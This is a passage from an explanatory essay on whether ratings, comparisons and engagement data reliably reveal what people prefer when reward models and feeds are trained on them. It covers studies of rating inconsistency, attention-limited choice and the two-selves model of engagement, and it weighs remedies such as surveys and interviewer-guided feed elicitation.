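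Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of method affects the finished system. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human ones were too expensive. Each reward model picked the best of 64 candidate answers to each of 553 new requests, and people judged these picks against an older model's answers. When people judged by comparison, a random candidate won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's pick 39.2%, and the comparison model's pick 45.1%. When they judged by rating, the ratings model's picks gained 5.0 points over a random candidate and the comparison model's picks gained 4.3.

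The comparison model looked clearly better when judged by comparisons, but no better when judged by the other method. That method favoured the model trained on its own kind of data by 0.7 points, which over 553 requests could easily be chance. A developer who used comparisons for both training and testing would have seen only the clear improvement.

More recent experiments have compared single scores with direct comparisons using AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one model that judges recorded speech usually gave a recording the same score with and without added silence, but chose the padded version in only 7% of direct comparisons. In *MENLO* (2025), a test of how native-sounding answers are in 47 languages, AI judges matched preferences up to 18 percentage points more often when they saw two answers together. Both results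 suggest that single scores hide small differences, though they don't show that people's scores do so to the same extent.

### Asking for an opinion that nobody has

Some ratings may not express any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. One source was PRISM, in which people in many countries rated AI answers from 1 to 100. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

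Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which ratings of identical material differed this much. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality can look either balanced or evasive. The ratings don't show which category a case belongs in, so the researchers decided mainly by asking whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. A careless annotator could also have produced the three ratings of the greeting.

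They suggest that developers repeat some questions and give less weight to people who answer inconsistently. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Removing the less consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The pattern could also arise because annotators who give nearly every dangerous request 100 have less room to vary than those who use the middle of the scale. Filtering for consistency might then select strict annotators rather than careful ones. Whether filtering leads to better reward models is still an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

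Unreliable answers matter less when the errors are random, because random errors largely cancel out. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping some of the winners and losers at random. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the average gap in score between winners and losers halved. But when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. People are least consistent about close pairs, so their real errors probably resemble the more harmful swaps.

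### Close calls and overlooked differences

If annotators split almost evenly between two answers, a reward model gives the answers almost equal scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that annotators may also split evenly because most of them overlooked something important, such as an error in a fluent answer. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are:

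ln[Pr(A) / Pr(B)] = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better the annotator would judge A to be than B after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much that difference affects the choice, and η is a default, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first.

Suppose 55% of annotators choose A, so the log-odds are ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If there is no default, this could result from full attention (β = 1) to a difference of 0.2 or one-tenth attention (β = 0.1) to a difference of 2. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.2 in both cases, although A is much better in the second.

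Collecting more votes makes the developer more certain of the 55%, but it reveals only the product of attention and the difference in value. Low attention also increases the number of votes needed to find out which answer is better. By Xing's lower bound, a developer who knows that the answers differ in value by 2, but not which is better, and accepts a 5% chance of error needs at least 2 votes at full attention and at least 82 at one-tenth attention.

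Uneven attention can even produce the wrong ranking when every majority is right. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Majority for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
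| B over C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

Attention might vary like this if A and C use almost the same words, so that readers skim past an error in C, while B openly contradicts that error.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows one score per answer, so A's lead over C has to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The votes give 0.2 for the first quantity and 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 for the second, so no set of scores can fit them. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best compromise is close to the one that minimises the squared errors in the log-odds. With C's score set at 0, and a and b as the scores of A and B, that means:

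2a − b = 0.4 and 2b − a = 0.8

The solution is a = 0.53 and b = 0.67. (Fitting the formula exactly gives 0.52 and 0.63.) B therefore ranks first, although A is the best answer and won both of its comparisons. B's easy win over C raised its score more than two narrow wins raised A's.

Counting wins instead of fitting scores would put A first in this example, but this assumes there is no default. If people strongly favour the first answer they see, and A always comes first, A could win 55% of the votes while being worse than B by 1, with β at 1 and η at 1.2. Xing proves that suitable defaults can make any set of values fit the votes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is more general, but in both cases anyone can defend a claim about values by changing the assumption about how values lead to choices.

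Xing looked for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the votes that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. Chance would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

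This is fairly good evidence against a single score for each model, but the misfit is small, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides (p = 0.06). It also doesn't point specifically to limited attention, because the votes come from many people with different requests, and majority preferences can form a cycle when voters want different things, as they did across Ruth's three contexts. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry fit treats such differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

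A developer can look for overlooked differences more directly by using texts that people have already ranked. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges compare school texts and student essays twice, with the order reversed the second time. Most of their contradictions were on pairs that people ranked close together, but every judge also contradicted itself on some pairs that people ranked far apart. A developer who saw only the judges' verdicts would have taken those pairs for close calls.

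### Engagement and the two selves

Social media companies have far more data than any team of annotators could produce, but users create it without saying what they think of the content. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

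In their model, a user looks at one item after another and has two selves. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive self insists on continuing with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. A wanted item is worth v on average, and W is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time. A session then has the following averages:

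- Length: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Benefit to the reflective self: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second part covers the extra items that only the impulsive self wanted. Two users can therefore have equally long sessions and get very different benefits from them. Here v is 2 and W is 1:

| q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
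|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

If the platform looked at the spread of session lengths as well as the average, it could tell these two users apart, because the first user's sessions vary more. But swapping p and q leaves the spread exactly the same. On average, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 sees five wanted items and one unwanted item, while a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 sees two wanted items and four unwanted ones. If the content is valuable enough for both to visit, the platform cannot distinguish this second pair by their session lengths, however many it records.

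The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit suddenly. Suppose the platform keeps q at 0.8 and raises p by making its content harder to put down. As p rises from 0 to 5/6, the average session grows from 5 items to 10, while the benefit falls from 5 to 0. Above 5/6, the reflective self expects to lose from each visit and stops coming. A platform that measured only engagement would see it rise steadily until the user left.

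Engagement is sometimes a good guide to what benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that choosing content for engagement works nearly as well as choosing it for benefit if none of the content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. When the two aims lead to different content, the more engaging content must either be harder to put down or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

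These conclusions depend on whose benefit the formula measures. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat the reflective self's preferences as the "actual" ones, much as the long-run criterion does for Martin. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, the second user's four extra items might be worth having. Someone who feels guilty about an hour of harmless videos may be judging that hour too severely. The model shows what follows if only the reflective self's preferences count, but session lengths can't show that this is right.

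### What each remedy assumes

Developers can collect more than one kind of evidence, and each addition helps only if a further assumption holds.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in several formats | Judgements that depend on the format | The formats don't share a bias |
| Survey users about their sessions | Whether longer sessions leave people better off | The survey answer should count for more than the behaviour |
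| Record response times | How large a difference seemed | People decide faster only because the difference seems larger |
| Give annotators more help | Differences that they overlooked | The help informs them without steering them |
| Ask users what they want | Goals that their behaviour doesn't show | People can foresee what they will want |

Using several formats would expose a preference that appears only in ratings or only in comparisons, but not a habit that affects both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings in PRISM and found that length, formatting and the wording of refusals were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. If annotators also choose the longer answer when they compare two, agreement between the formats is weak evidence of what they prefer. Bansal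 and colleagues found no such effect of length in their data, so a developer would have to check each dataset for it.

Surveys can distinguish the two users whose sessions both average nine items. Suppose each user rates how worthwhile every session was, and the ratings match the benefit in the model. The first user's ratings will rise by 1 for every extra item, because she wanted all of them. The second user's will average 1 however long the session was, because longer sessions contain more unwanted items as well as more wanted ones. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using a small number of surveys to learn where engagement data can be trusted, since platforms can't survey people often enough to replace that data.

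This assumes that people accurately report how much they benefit and that their reports should take precedence over their scrolling. A user who has just finished a two-hour session may answer out of embarrassment. A developer could get stronger evidence by letting randomly chosen users set a limit in advance, then asking them weeks later whether they want to keep it. That would still give priority to what users say when they aren't scrolling.

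Response times can reveal how large a difference seemed, as they do in the economic models of noisy choice. Xing examined an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice, by contrast, carried almost no information about the size of the difference.

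Xing suggests that response times could therefore separate a near-tie from a large difference that annotators failed to resolve, but this seems too optimistic for written answers. An annotator who never notices an error won't decide faster because the error is serious. Long answers also take longer to read, and bored annotators decide quickly regardless of quality. Response times might identify careless annotators, but they measure the difference that annotators perceived, so they don't help detect differences that annotators missed.

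A developer could test for overlooked differences by giving some annotators more time or a list of checked facts. If 55% choose A after skimming and 85% choose it after seeing the facts, the near-even split was probably due to limited attention. If the figure stays at 55%, the answers are more likely to be close in quality. The developer would be assuming, as Allcott and Taubinsky did in their study of light-bulb buyers, that the information only corrected an oversight. But a fact sheet could also lead annotators to give accuracy more weight relative to tone or clarity.

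In the PRISM data, people's specific requests were a better guide to what they preferred than their general priorities were. Before rating any answers, participants said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual or creative. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality priority tended to favour models that others considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text measure of that quality. Length counted less in an answer's favour with people who had asked for briefer answers, even if they had asked in a previous conversation, and more with people who had asked for longer ones.

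Knowing all this about a person improved predictions of their next choice by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11. Most people had only about six conversations, which may be too few to learn from. But Chen and colleagues also cite a study that brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found only marginal gains from training a model on one person's preferences instead of everyone's.

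People may also be unreliable when describing their own choices. Wu had 50 annotators choose between AI answers and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Annotators failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, so forgetting may partly explain this. Even so, a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that an annotator preferred the answer it describes.

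Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, try to get better reasons by asking only what an answer lacks. They turn each comment into a score by measuring how similar its wording is to the answer's. This produced fewer ties than ordinary numerical ratings, which gives the reward model more to learn from but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

An experiment with social media feeds gives the best recent evidence that careful questioning can help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted. An AI interviewer then questioned half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and awkward cases, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in light-hearted posts. The other half revised their descriptions alone, with similar instructions. A program then used each description to select and rank real posts from Bluesky.

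Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed, and 23% were neutral. They also rated more posts in the resulting feed as wanted and fewer as unwanted. People who had worked alone were split almost evenly. The instructions were similar in both groups, so the interview itself probably made the difference. It helped most when people's first descriptions had left out their more specific or unusual preferences, which suggests that it filled those gaps.

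The interviewer could also have suggested some of the preferences it recorded. Popowski and colleagues could test this by having each person interviewed twice, by interviewers who raise the same topics in a different order and with different examples. If both interviews led to much the same feed, the interviewer's suggestions probably mattered little. The researchers could then let people switch freely between that feed and an engagement-based one for a month, to learn whether the interview-based feed serves them better in daily use. If people kept asking for the interview-based feed but spent their evenings on the other, their stated preference would conflict with their behaviour, and the developer would need a reason to trust one over the other.
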